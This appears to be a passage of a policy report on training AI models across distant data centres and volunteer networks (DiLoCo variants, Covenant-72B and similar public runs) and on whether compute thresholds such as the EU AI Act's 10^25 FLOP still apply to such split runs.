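One experiment with more replicas suggests that the loss in quality could grow faster than Epoch AI's rule implies. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, researchers at Pluralis Research trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on single-chip workers that synchronised every 100 steps. After 10 billion tokens, DiLoCo's perplexity was 18.65 with eight workers, against 17.53 for data parallelism, and 19.99 against 17.22 with 16 workers and the same total batch. Prediction error is the logarithm of perplexity, so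 DiLoCo's error was about 2% higher than data parallelism's with eight workers and about 5% higher with 16. The experiment may have exaggerated this penalty because, unlike the Google team, the researchers did not tune each setting separately, and they stopped at a third of the text they considered optimal.

The two teams also disagree about how long replicas can safely train apart. Google found that longer gaps between synchronisations did less harm to larger models, in tests of gaps up to 300 steps. Pluralis found that a 1,000-step gap barely affected a 160-million-parameter model but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The Google team adjusted the size of the outer step to suit each gap, while the Pluralis team kept it fixed. The largest Pluralis model also trained for only about 19,000 steps, so a 1,000-step gap allowed only about 19 synchronisations. The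 Google result seems the better guide to a long frontier run, which would have many more.

Epoch AI's figure of 10,000 fits a network of volunteers' computers better than a company with several large data centres. Any number of chips on a shared fast local network can combine their gradients at every step and count as one replica. If each eightfold increase in replicas multiplied the compute needed by 1.5, a run with ten replicas would need about 1.6 times the compute of a single-site run.

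### Waiting for other sites

Some developers avoid the learning penalty altogether by paying for good links and synchronising at every step. NVIDIA tested this with Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter language model. It first trained the model on 3,072 chips in one data centre in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres and a 21-millisecond round trip away.

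The chips in each data centre first combined their own gradients, so only the combined result had to travel between the cities. The software also sent it in pieces while the chips were computing. The split run reached over 96% of the single-site speed, and the chips achieved 49% of their theoretical peak instead of 51%. At that rate, a job that takes 30 days at one site would take about 31. Because the sites still combined their gradients at every step, the model should have learned as much per FLOP as it would have in one building.

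NVIDIA reported the delay on the link but not its capacity. Few groups outside large companies could rent thousands of chips in two well-connected data centres, but companies that can may lose very little by splitting a run between distant sites.

In November 2026, Core Automation carried out a training run on clusters about 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25 Gbit/s link. Light in optical fibre takes about 145 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, seven times the delay in NVIDIA's test. Sending the 160-gigabit gradient from the earlier 10-billion-parameter example over this link would take 6.4 seconds, which would still be a serious delay at every training step. Distance and link speed alone are not enough to determine how much time or quality such a run loses.

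The Google scaling study includes a simulation of how much capacity the links need. For a model with the design of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, data parallelism needed 127 Gbit/s to keep the chips busy half the time and 324 Gbit/s to keep them busy 95% of the time. DiLoCo with 300 steps between synchronisations needed 0.7 and 13 Gbit/s for the same two levels. The simulation covers only waiting time and involved no training, so it doesn't show how the long gaps between synchronisations would affect learning.

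On household connections, developers have to choose between waiting and learning. The Pluralis team measured the quality of its 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight workers and simulated how busy the chips would be at 200 megabits per second:

| Method | Time chips spend computing | Perplexity after 30 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1% | 14.85 |
| DiLoCo, synchronising every 100 steps | 53% | 15.52 |
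| Factored Gossip DiLoCo without waiting | 100% | 15.91 |

In the last row, each worker keeps training from its own latest weights while the average of all the workers' weights is in transit. When the average arrives, the worker applies its newest changes to it. The chips never stop, but the workers start each round from slightly different weights, which makes their changes noisier. Training on a trillion tokens would take 16 weeks this way and 29 weeks with DiLoCo.

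Data parallelism gave the best model, but its chips would compute only 1% of the time, so the same job would take decades. The experiment was tiny by frontier standards, as its main runs used about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/37,000 of the European threshold.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: training that does not stop for failures

Chip failures, like slow links, cause waiting, because a run that keeps all its chips in step has to stop when one fails. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. The original DiLoCo does not solve this problem, since all the replicas still wait for the slowest at every synchronisation.

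In April 2026 a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research published a version without this constraint, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each "learner", a group of chips, trains its own copy of the model at its own speed. A "syncer", a program on ordinary processors, holds the shared weights and merges the learners' work.

As in Streaming DiLoCo, the model travels in fragments. The team used 24, and the syncer handles one at each step. An update proceeds as follows:

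1. Each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the tests this minimum was one.
3. If the network has time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. The team calls this the grace window.
4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their changes and applies the outer momentum step.
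5. It sends the new fragment to the learners, which have continued training in the meantime and now replace their own version.

Faster learners process more text between updates, so the syncer gives their changes more weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

If two learners process the same number of tokens per step but one completes 12 steps and the other 24, the slower one gets half the weight. A failed learner gets no weight until it recovers, copies the current state from another learner and rejoins. The syncer also averages the lengths and directions of the learners' changes separately, because a plain average is shorter than the individual changes when they point in different directions. This improved results with many learners.

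The team tested how the system handles failures by simulating a large cluster while training on a few thousand real chips. They measured goodput, the share of available computing time that goes into useful training. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing once a year, eight learners reached 88% goodput. Data parallelism reached 58% if it could continue with the remaining chips after a failure and 27% if it could not. In effect, dividing the cluster into eight made it as reliable as a conventional cluster with an eighth of the chips.

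Quality hardly changed. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests. Trained with data parallelism under the same failures, it averaged 69.7 and 59.4. The two methods also scored about the same on models with up to 9 billion parameters and on mixture-of-experts models. However, scores like these varied by several tenths of a point between runs for no clear reason, so they cannot rule out a learning penalty of the size that the earlier Google study found with eight replicas. The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/330 of the European threshold.

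The test with mixed hardware shows how waiting and learning trade off. The team ran eight learners on two kinds of Google's own AI chips, and the slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest. It then added further random variation in speed:

| When the syncer merges | Goodput | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| After one learner reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
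| After one learner reports, plus the grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer often merged work from only one learner, and the resulting model was much worse. Adding the window, a short wait during which the learners kept training, restored the quality.

Learners can also join in the middle of a run, so the list of sites can change during training. In one experiment, the team started with four learners and at times used 16, to imitate chips that become free at night. The run finished in 62% of the original time, with the same total compute and about the same scores. Data parallelism with the same extra chips took 80% of the original time.

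Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary on Google DeepMind's website, that the team used a new method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard says existing internet connections between data centres can reach. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

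The factor of 20 compares two ways of training over slow links, not split training with training in a single data centre, where the conventional method would not have had this delay. One company controlled all four regions and the network between them, so the test did not include the problems of strangers pooling their machines.

### Limits on the size of the model

Memory is one limit, because every DiLoCo replica has to hold the entire model. In the Pluralis experiments, training a model with only 1.5 billion parameters took up to 30 of the 40 gigabytes of memory on each worker's chip. Developers can avoid this limit with pipeline parallelism.

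Connection speed also limits the size of model that a split run can practically train. Epoch AI calculates that a home connection uploading at 60 megabits per second can exchange the 32-bit gradients of a model with about 600 million parameters in ten minutes. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over such connections with plain data parallelism. Sending updates less often and compressing them raises the limit. Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will not stop decentralised training from growing, but cautions that developers have not yet tried many of these techniques at scale or in combination.

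Larger models make the problem harder, though. Doubling a model's size doubles each uncompressed message. It also requires about four times the training compute, so a developer who wants to finish in the same time needs about four times as many chips. On Epoch AI's assumptions about batch size, this shortens the computing time between exchanges by almost 40%, so the sites have less time to send more data. The developer can respond with faster links, or with longer gaps between exchanges or stronger compression, both of which may reduce quality.

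The largest test of a slow link in these studies used a model with 107 billion parameters. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, describes how the developers of a method called DiLoCoX partially trained this model, using software to limit the connections between their machines to 1 Gbit/s. They reported that training was 357 times faster than with ordinary synchronisation, with a negligible effect on how well the model learned. Because the run was partial and the network was simulated, the test cannot show whether small losses would build up over trillions of tokens.

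### Why inefficiency brings a total-compute threshold closer

A threshold on total compute counts the FLOP a developer performs, regardless of how much the model learns from them. If a split run needs more FLOP than a single-site run to reach the same quality, its model will be weaker when it reaches the threshold. If it needs p times as many, the best model it can produce below a threshold of T FLOP is about as good as a single-site model trained with T/p FLOP.

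Epoch AI's figure for eight replicas gives p = 1.5, so a split run that stopped just below 10^25 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from a single-site run of 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the sixfold penalty for 10,000 replicas were right, the equivalent would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Splitting a run is therefore a slight handicap under a rule that adds up the compute from all sites.

Time that chips spend waiting does not add to a run's compute total under the European Commission's hardware-based formula, because the formula includes the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Waiting does count toward a limit on one cloud customer's use if the cloud company calculates that use from chip-hours alone. Chips that compute 53% of the time, as in the DiLoCo run on household connections, need almost twice as many hours for the same job, so the customer would reach the limit sooner. Inefficiency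 does not bring a run closer to a threshold on the capacity of a single cluster, because that capacity depends on the chips at one site and not on how efficiently they train the model.

Splitting a run is the smallest handicap for the developers most able to train a frontier model. NVIDIA's method should have no learning penalty, and DiLoCo with two replicas matched or beat ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion parameters. A company with a few large, well-connected sites would reach a total-compute threshold with about the same model quality as a company with one site. The argument that splitting is a handicap applies mainly to networks of many small machines on slow links.

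Algorithmic progress also offsets the penalty of splitting a run over time. If it is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, the estimate cited earlier, it makes up for a 1.5-fold penalty in about five months and a sixfold one in about two years.

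## How far have public runs come, and who could split a frontier run?

The largest public training run over the internet, measured in FLOP, produced the language model Covenant-72B in March 2026. Pre-training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or 1/21 of the European threshold. The biggest AI companies have trained models with at least a thousand times as much compute, and several already link data centres in different places.

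These are the main public runs that trained a model from scratch over long distances, with FLOP worked out from the 6ND rule:

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo test | July 2024 | 1.1 billion | up to 370 billion | up to 2.4 × 10^21 | Four sites in three countries |
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved machines at once |
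| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, open to anyone with the hardware |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 rented chips in five US data centres |

### Prime Intellect's runs

Google DeepMind published DiLoCo in 2023 without releasing a system that outsiders could use. Prime Intellect built one. Its paper *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) describes training a model with 1.1 billion parameters at four sites, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each rented from a different cloud company. The sites trained independently for about 67 minutes, then spent five minutes, or 6.9% of the total time, exchanging updates over connections of 127 to 935 megabits per second.

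When the sites synchronised every 125 steps, the model nearly matched a conventionally trained model with the same compute. When they synchronised every 500 steps, it learned more slowly at first, and Prime Intellect stopped the run before it could tell whether the gap would close.

INTELLECT-1 followed within months and used about 25 times as much compute. Prime Intellect coordinated the run and chose who could take part. The contributors' machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for about seven, sending each number in the update as 8 bits. The model was weak for its time, but so were others trained with so little compute. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute.

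For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect turned to reinforcement learning, the training stage that is easiest to divide. It started from QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and let anyone with suitable hardware generate attempts at problems. More than 800 machines took part, and together they did about four times as much computing as the separate group of machines that updated the weights. According to Epoch AI, this was the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. A related project, SYNTHETIC-2, used scattered machines to produce synthetic training data.

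Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on conventional centralised infrastructure. That run was larger and combined fine-tuning with asynchronous reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks its success prepares the way for bigger decentralised runs, since the same training method can work with distant machines. The run also suggests that a company committed to decentralised training may still choose a single cluster when it can get one.

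### Consilience and Protocol Models

Nous Research, another startup, trained Consilience on its own network, called Psyche. Its method, DeMo, synchronises at every step but, like SparseLoCo, sends only the larger changes and saves up the rest. Nous Research approved the participants.

Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, yet the version from its first run scored lower on all seven tests that Covenant AI later gave both models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it scored 24.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. The two runs differed in method, data and model design, so the results don't show which of these caused the lower scores. They do show that a run can use a lot of compute and still produce a poor model.

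Pluralis Research split each model's layers between participants and calls the results Protocol Models. Besides the 8-billion-parameter model it trained across four regions, it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network, according to Epoch AI.

### Covenant-72B and the problem of strangers

When strangers can join a training run, they may send useless updates to collect a reward, copy someone else's updates, or try to damage the model. Runs limited to approved participants mostly avoid this problem. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, and used a system called Gauntlet to check their work.

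After each round, a program called a validator tests a sample of the updates. It measures the model's error on a little text before and after applying an update, and checks whether the update lowers the error more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant probably copied the work or trained on something else, and gets a negative score. The validator then selects the best contributors for the round. The system rescales unusually large updates so no participant can dominate the average.

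The contributors used SparseLoCo and synchronised every 30 steps. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1 at its peak. *Covenant-72B* compares the result with other models:

| Model | Where developers trained it | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
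| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10^22 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Single cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Single cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Single cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text. Covenant-72B roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 70B with 57% of its compute. Better training text, rather than splitting the run, may explain the difference in compute. Developers have learned to choose better text since Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Covenant AI finished pre-training on a richer mixture that included mathematics and code. The comparison suggests that splitting did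 no great harm, but it can't measure a penalty of the size discussed in the previous section.

In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026". He considered Covenant AI's way of training it the unusual part.

The run was more open than its predecessors, but participation was still limited. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but each round included updates from an average of only 17, and the system allowed at most 20. Each participant needed a powerful server, which Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says rents for about $50 an hour. Cruz argues that this closed the run to almost everyone in practice, even though its protocol was open. Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which has a competing method, but the price supports the argument.

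Covenant AI also kept control of the important decisions, so a regulator would have had little trouble identifying a coordinator. It chose the model and the data, and carried out the final fine-tuning separately. It extended the training schedule when fewer participants turned up than planned, and reduced the size of the outer steps when progress stalled late in the run. The participants exchanged their updates through storage from one commercial company, Cloudflare.

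### Since March 2026

No later public run over the internet appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. Some have exceeded it in other ways.

Macrocosmos's Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 of the compute, because the company stopped training after about two days to save money. Cruz presents the run as a demonstration that the system works and doesn't claim to have produced a finished model. The company divided the layers into 16 groups and kept three copies of each group, each copy on its own chip, across five US data centres. It reports that training ran at about 65% of the speed of equivalent machines in a single data centre. At the reported 9,000 tokens a second, matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken almost four years.

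Macrocosmos rented the machines itself, so strangers could not join. It was cautious because a 15-billion-parameter run it had opened to anyone in June 2025 failed almost at once under overload and deliberate attacks. The company then spent most of a year on a much smaller model. It plans to readmit untrusted participants in stages.

Covenant AI soon left the Bittensor network, on 10 April 2026, in a dispute over governance, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the team dismissed the network's decentralisation as theatre, while those who stayed planned a trillion-parameter model. Their organiser, known as Const, wrote "We are going to train 1 Trillion" in a post that TAO Daily quotes.

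The model they released in August had 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains how they made it. Participants worked separately rather than in one synchronised run. Each took the current best model, trained it further however they liked, and submitted the result. If a submission had clearly lower error on a set of test passages, it replaced the current model as everyone's starting point. Over 70 days the organisers ran 2,163 of these comparisons, and the submission won 203.

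Teutonic-I scored 75.3 on MMLU and averaged 62.3 over 11 tests, compared with 67.1 and 57.6 for Covenant-72B, a model more than eight times its size. The comparison is uncertain because participants chose their own training data and the organisers describe no check for test questions in that data. But the contest produced a usable model by passing weights from one developer to the next, which needs no fast links. Passing weights this way also makes the total compute hard to calculate, because an investigator would need records from every participant whose work survived into the final model and would have to decide whether to count the 1,960 losing attempts.

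Open training does not require scattered machines. In September 2026 the non-profit Open Athena began training a mixture-of-experts model in public, releasing its code and training logs as it went. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, describes a conventional cluster with fast internal links. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that a charitable foundation donated the computing and that the plan was to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times as much as Covenant-72B, a quarter of the European threshold, and more than any public network had assembled over the internet.

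### What the developers want

The developers of these systems present them as a way for more people to help build AI. In announcing OpenDiLoCo, Prime Intellect wrote that the power to shape AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and said it wanted to create open, collectively owned models. Covenant AI hopes that pooling cheaper, scattered machines will let groups that could never finance a big data centre build large models. Cruz adds the economic aim of using older and idle chips.

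These are reasonable aims, and the developers have acted on some of them. Covenant AI published its model's weights, along with versions from earlier in the run, under a licence that lets anyone use them. A developer trying to hide a run from a regulator would be unlikely to do that. But someone with other intentions could still use the same methods.

Their supporters sometimes go further. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that people who see AI as a contest between the United States and China are missing a third competitor that is closing in. The evidence on training compute, which thresholds measure, suggests that this competitor is not closing in.

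### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, which it considered the largest run of any kind at the time. It found that the compute used by decentralised projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculated that decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031.

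Growth since then has been slower. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 in early 2026. Compute therefore grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which would only keep pace with the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, and starting from the small OpenDiLoCo test would give a rate above 20-fold a year. But most of that growth came in the second half of 2024, and there appears to have been no larger run in the nine months after Covenant-72B's release.

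Frontier runs have grown in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the largest run grew five-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, or 10,000 times Covenant-72B. Data-centre capacity gives a similar figure. Epoch AI calculates that a site drawing a gigawatt of power could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 6,000 times Covenant-72B. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster on that scale at Meta, which credits the first phase for its recent Muse models. These figures are rough because companies rarely publish their FLOP totals, but the gap between public and frontier runs has probably widened.

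Epoch AI also compared computing speeds, and its figure for Covenant AI's network looks too high. It put the network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 1/300 of a frontier data centre. At that speed the whole of Covenant-72B would have taken six days, yet training was under way in December and the company announced the model on 10 March. The settings in *Covenant-72B* give a lower number. In each 21-minute round, about 17 participants processed 11.8 million tokens each:

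17 × (11.8 × 10^6) × 6 × (72 × 10^9) ≈ 8.7 × 10^19 FLOP per round

Dividing this by the length of a round gives about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second. At that rate, the run would have taken around 80 days, which fits the dates much better. The network was therefore more than 4,000 times slower than Epoch AI's frontier data centre. It would have needed over four years to reach the European threshold, which the data centre could reach in about nine hours.

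### Could volunteers close the gap?

There is plenty of computing power outside the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million NVIDIA H100s, and that the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. The difficulty is persuading thousands of owners to lend or rent their chips to the same project, so Epoch AI looked for precedents.

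Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, uses its members' computers to simulate how proteins move, which helps researchers design drugs. During the COVID-19 pandemic it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, about 35 times the speed of Covenant AI's network. Over 100 days, that would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and about the scale of the original GPT-4.

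This comparison overstates how useful the donated devices would be for training. Gensyn's *GPT@home* counts 2 million devices, so each contributed an average of about 1.2 trillion operations a second. The A100 chip from the first section is about 260 times faster. Protein simulations also break up into separate jobs that a home computer can complete alone, whereas a large language model would not fit on most of these devices. Each device would have to hold a few layers and constantly exchange data with others. Folding@home is good evidence that millions of people will donate computing to a cause they care about, but much weaker evidence that they could train a model with it.

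Bitcoin shows that a payment scheme with no central owner can attract investment on the scale of a frontier data centre. Epoch AI values the machines and buildings that maintain the Bitcoin network at about $30 billion, and estimates that the same money could build a gigawatt site capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run, although Bitcoin machines cannot train language models. But Bitcoin's contributors earn a currency with an established market, while networks like Bittensor would need participants to believe in the value of a model that may be obsolete by the time they finish training it.

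Epoch AI concluded from these precedents that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer training, they could produce models trained with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralised models of 2025. A 50-fold increase would take them past the European threshold, and a 5,000-fold increase would take them to about the current frontier. This growth would take three to six years at the rate Epoch AI assumed, and the frontier would have advanced by then. Epoch AI does not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade.

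### Companies that link their own campuses

A company with several large data centres faces none of these recruitment problems. It owns the chips, trusts its own staff and can pay for a private network.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical training run that draws 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can generate. Because no single place could easily supply that much, Epoch AI spread the run over 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable.

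The study assumes ordinary data parallelism with synchronisation at every step. The cluster would process one batch of text about every five seconds, and Epoch AI allowed 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for exchanging gradients. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable, so distance is a minor obstacle compared with bandwidth. Exchanging gradients for the imagined 72-trillion-parameter model in the remaining time would require a link with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major cable under the Atlantic.

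Even so, the network would cost only about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and another $150 billion for the chips. The run could last 100 days and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 100 times the training compute of Grok 4 and about 100,000 times that of Covenant-72B. At worst, the exchanges would add five days. The run would also avoid the learning penalty of low-communication methods.

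Epoch AI still expected companies to prefer single campuses where they could get enough power. Long links add ways for a run to fail, and building in many places means dealing with many permit systems. Some future training method might also need faster connections than distant sites can have. The study predicted that companies would build sites of up to about one or a few gigawatts each and start linking them when they wanted 10 gigawatts or more.

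Companies have started to link sites at a smaller scale. Google trained its first Gemini model at several sites, each with several clusters, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. The research firm SemiAnalysis described four Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away, and expected them to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Microsoft is building a network that would let it train one model across different regions. NVIDIA's two-city test, described in the previous section, had already shown that a distance of 1,000 kilometres need not slow training much.

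By late 2026 suppliers were selling links between data centres as a product category, which the industry calls "scale-across" networking to distinguish it from networking inside a building. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) presents such links as part of Meta's standard network plans. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on connections between regions. By the figures in Epoch AI's study, 100,000 chips would draw about 270 megawatts, so the pressure to link sites seems to begin well below the multi-gigawatt scale that Epoch AI predicted.

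Smaller companies can buy the same equipment. *Scale-across AI*, a November 2026 case study by the network supplier DriveNets, reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber used DriveNets products to join two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one cluster. This equipment lets more companies link sites, but a company that joins two modest data centres still has only the chips already in them.

### Groups of states

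Governments fall between volunteers and the largest companies. They can pay for large machines and order public institutions to cooperate, but few have a site that could compete with the biggest private ones.

Chinese developers have more to gain than most from combining chips at scattered sites, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database built from satellite images and building permits, includes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 14 centres of that size. But linking sites doesn't increase a country's total supply of chips.

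European countries already share public supercomputers. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on such machines, which experts had thought unfeasible. That makes it plausible for several governments to train a large model together by connecting their national centres. They would face smaller technical obstacles than a volunteer network, because they would be connecting a few large sites with good links. But they would have to agree on who pays, who controls the weights and whose law applies.

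### What this means for thresholds

Writers disagree about whether distributed training undermines compute thresholds, partly because they had different developers in mind.

The policy analyst Dean Ball expects thresholds to fail. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay written soon after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that almost everyone in AI would benefit from better ways to split a run. Large companies want to escape local power limits, universities want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers want to make up for export controls. He expected progress because so many people were working on the problem. He was most concerned about rules that make data centres check the identity of customers above a certain level of use, since people who want to avoid the checks would know what level to stay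 below.

Ball wasn't sure whether a run could span data centres owned by different companies or use different kinds of chip. Both are now possible at a modest scale. OpenDiLoCo had already used four cloud companies, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments mixed two generations of hardware. Ball's prediction about incentives has held up well, as the new market for links between data centres shows.

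His argument works much better against thresholds on customer use than against thresholds on total training compute, because splitting a run does not lower that total. The developers he worried about, those outside the leading companies, also still have to get the compute. At the rental price Cruz gives and the training speed of Covenant-72B, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million. A run the size of Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion, not counting the extra losses of a bigger network.

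That expense is central to the opposite view. In 2025 Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported that the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz thought fears about split runs were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even with all their sites combined. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The article added that the sites would be too big to hide and that connecting them would require conspicuous construction.

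The figures support this for frontier runs. Every known run near the frontier has come from a large company, and the public networks are thousands of times smaller. The point about construction is weaker than it was. Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four regions needed no more than existing connections can provide, so a split run may not need new cables. Not all large sites are on record, either. Epoch AI's database, the most detailed public list, covered 86 sites in September 2026, with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, though researchers are still adding sites and governments have better sources than outsiders do.

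The number of capable developers also depends on the threshold. A dozen owners may be the right figure for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but many more organisations could afford the $35 million needed to rent enough computing for 10^25, and they could rent it from several providers. To address this, Heim and Pilz propose that cloud companies share information about their customers, so at that threshold their case depends on an arrangement that governments would have to set up.

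Transformer's article made an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the magazine that nobody understood this area well yet. INTELLECT-2 partly supports the exception, since it used far more machines than any of the pre-training runs. But most of those machines only generated attempts for a model that Alibaba had already trained in the usual way.

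Epoch AI takes a position between these two. It doubts that scattered networks will reach the frontier soon, but points out that governments cannot enforce a rule by watching large data centres if a model is small enough to train without one. As networks grow, larger models will be able to avoid this kind of enforcement.

Covenant-72B, the largest public run so far, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25. If the largest public run grew 20-fold a year, it would pass 10^25 in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the beginning of 2028. At fivefold a year, the rate seen between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. The lack of a larger run since March 2026 makes the earlier dates doubtful. Public runs are still much closer to the European threshold than to the frontier, because the threshold is fixed while frontier runs keep growing.

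The limit matters only where enforcement depends on finding the data centre. Covenant AI published its model, methods and name, so a regulator could have contacted the company without knowing where any of the chips were.

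## Do the thresholds in force count a split run as one?

When one developer trains a model at several sites, the thresholds in force count the work as one run. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 both apply to the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. It is less clear how the thresholds apply when unrelated developers each do part of the training. Location did matter in parts of Executive Order 14110, the American order that President Trump revoked.

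### The text of the AI Act

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP, where "its" refers to the model. The article sets no conditions on buildings, owners, countries or network speed, and no time limit after which earlier training stops counting.

Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, "cumulative" covers all activities and methods intended to improve the model before deployment. Pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning are only examples, so a new training method with the same purpose would also count.

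The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy that includes the amendments, still has the figure of 10^25. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no change to Article 51 or to Article 52, which covers notification. The duties for general-purpose models also kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review.

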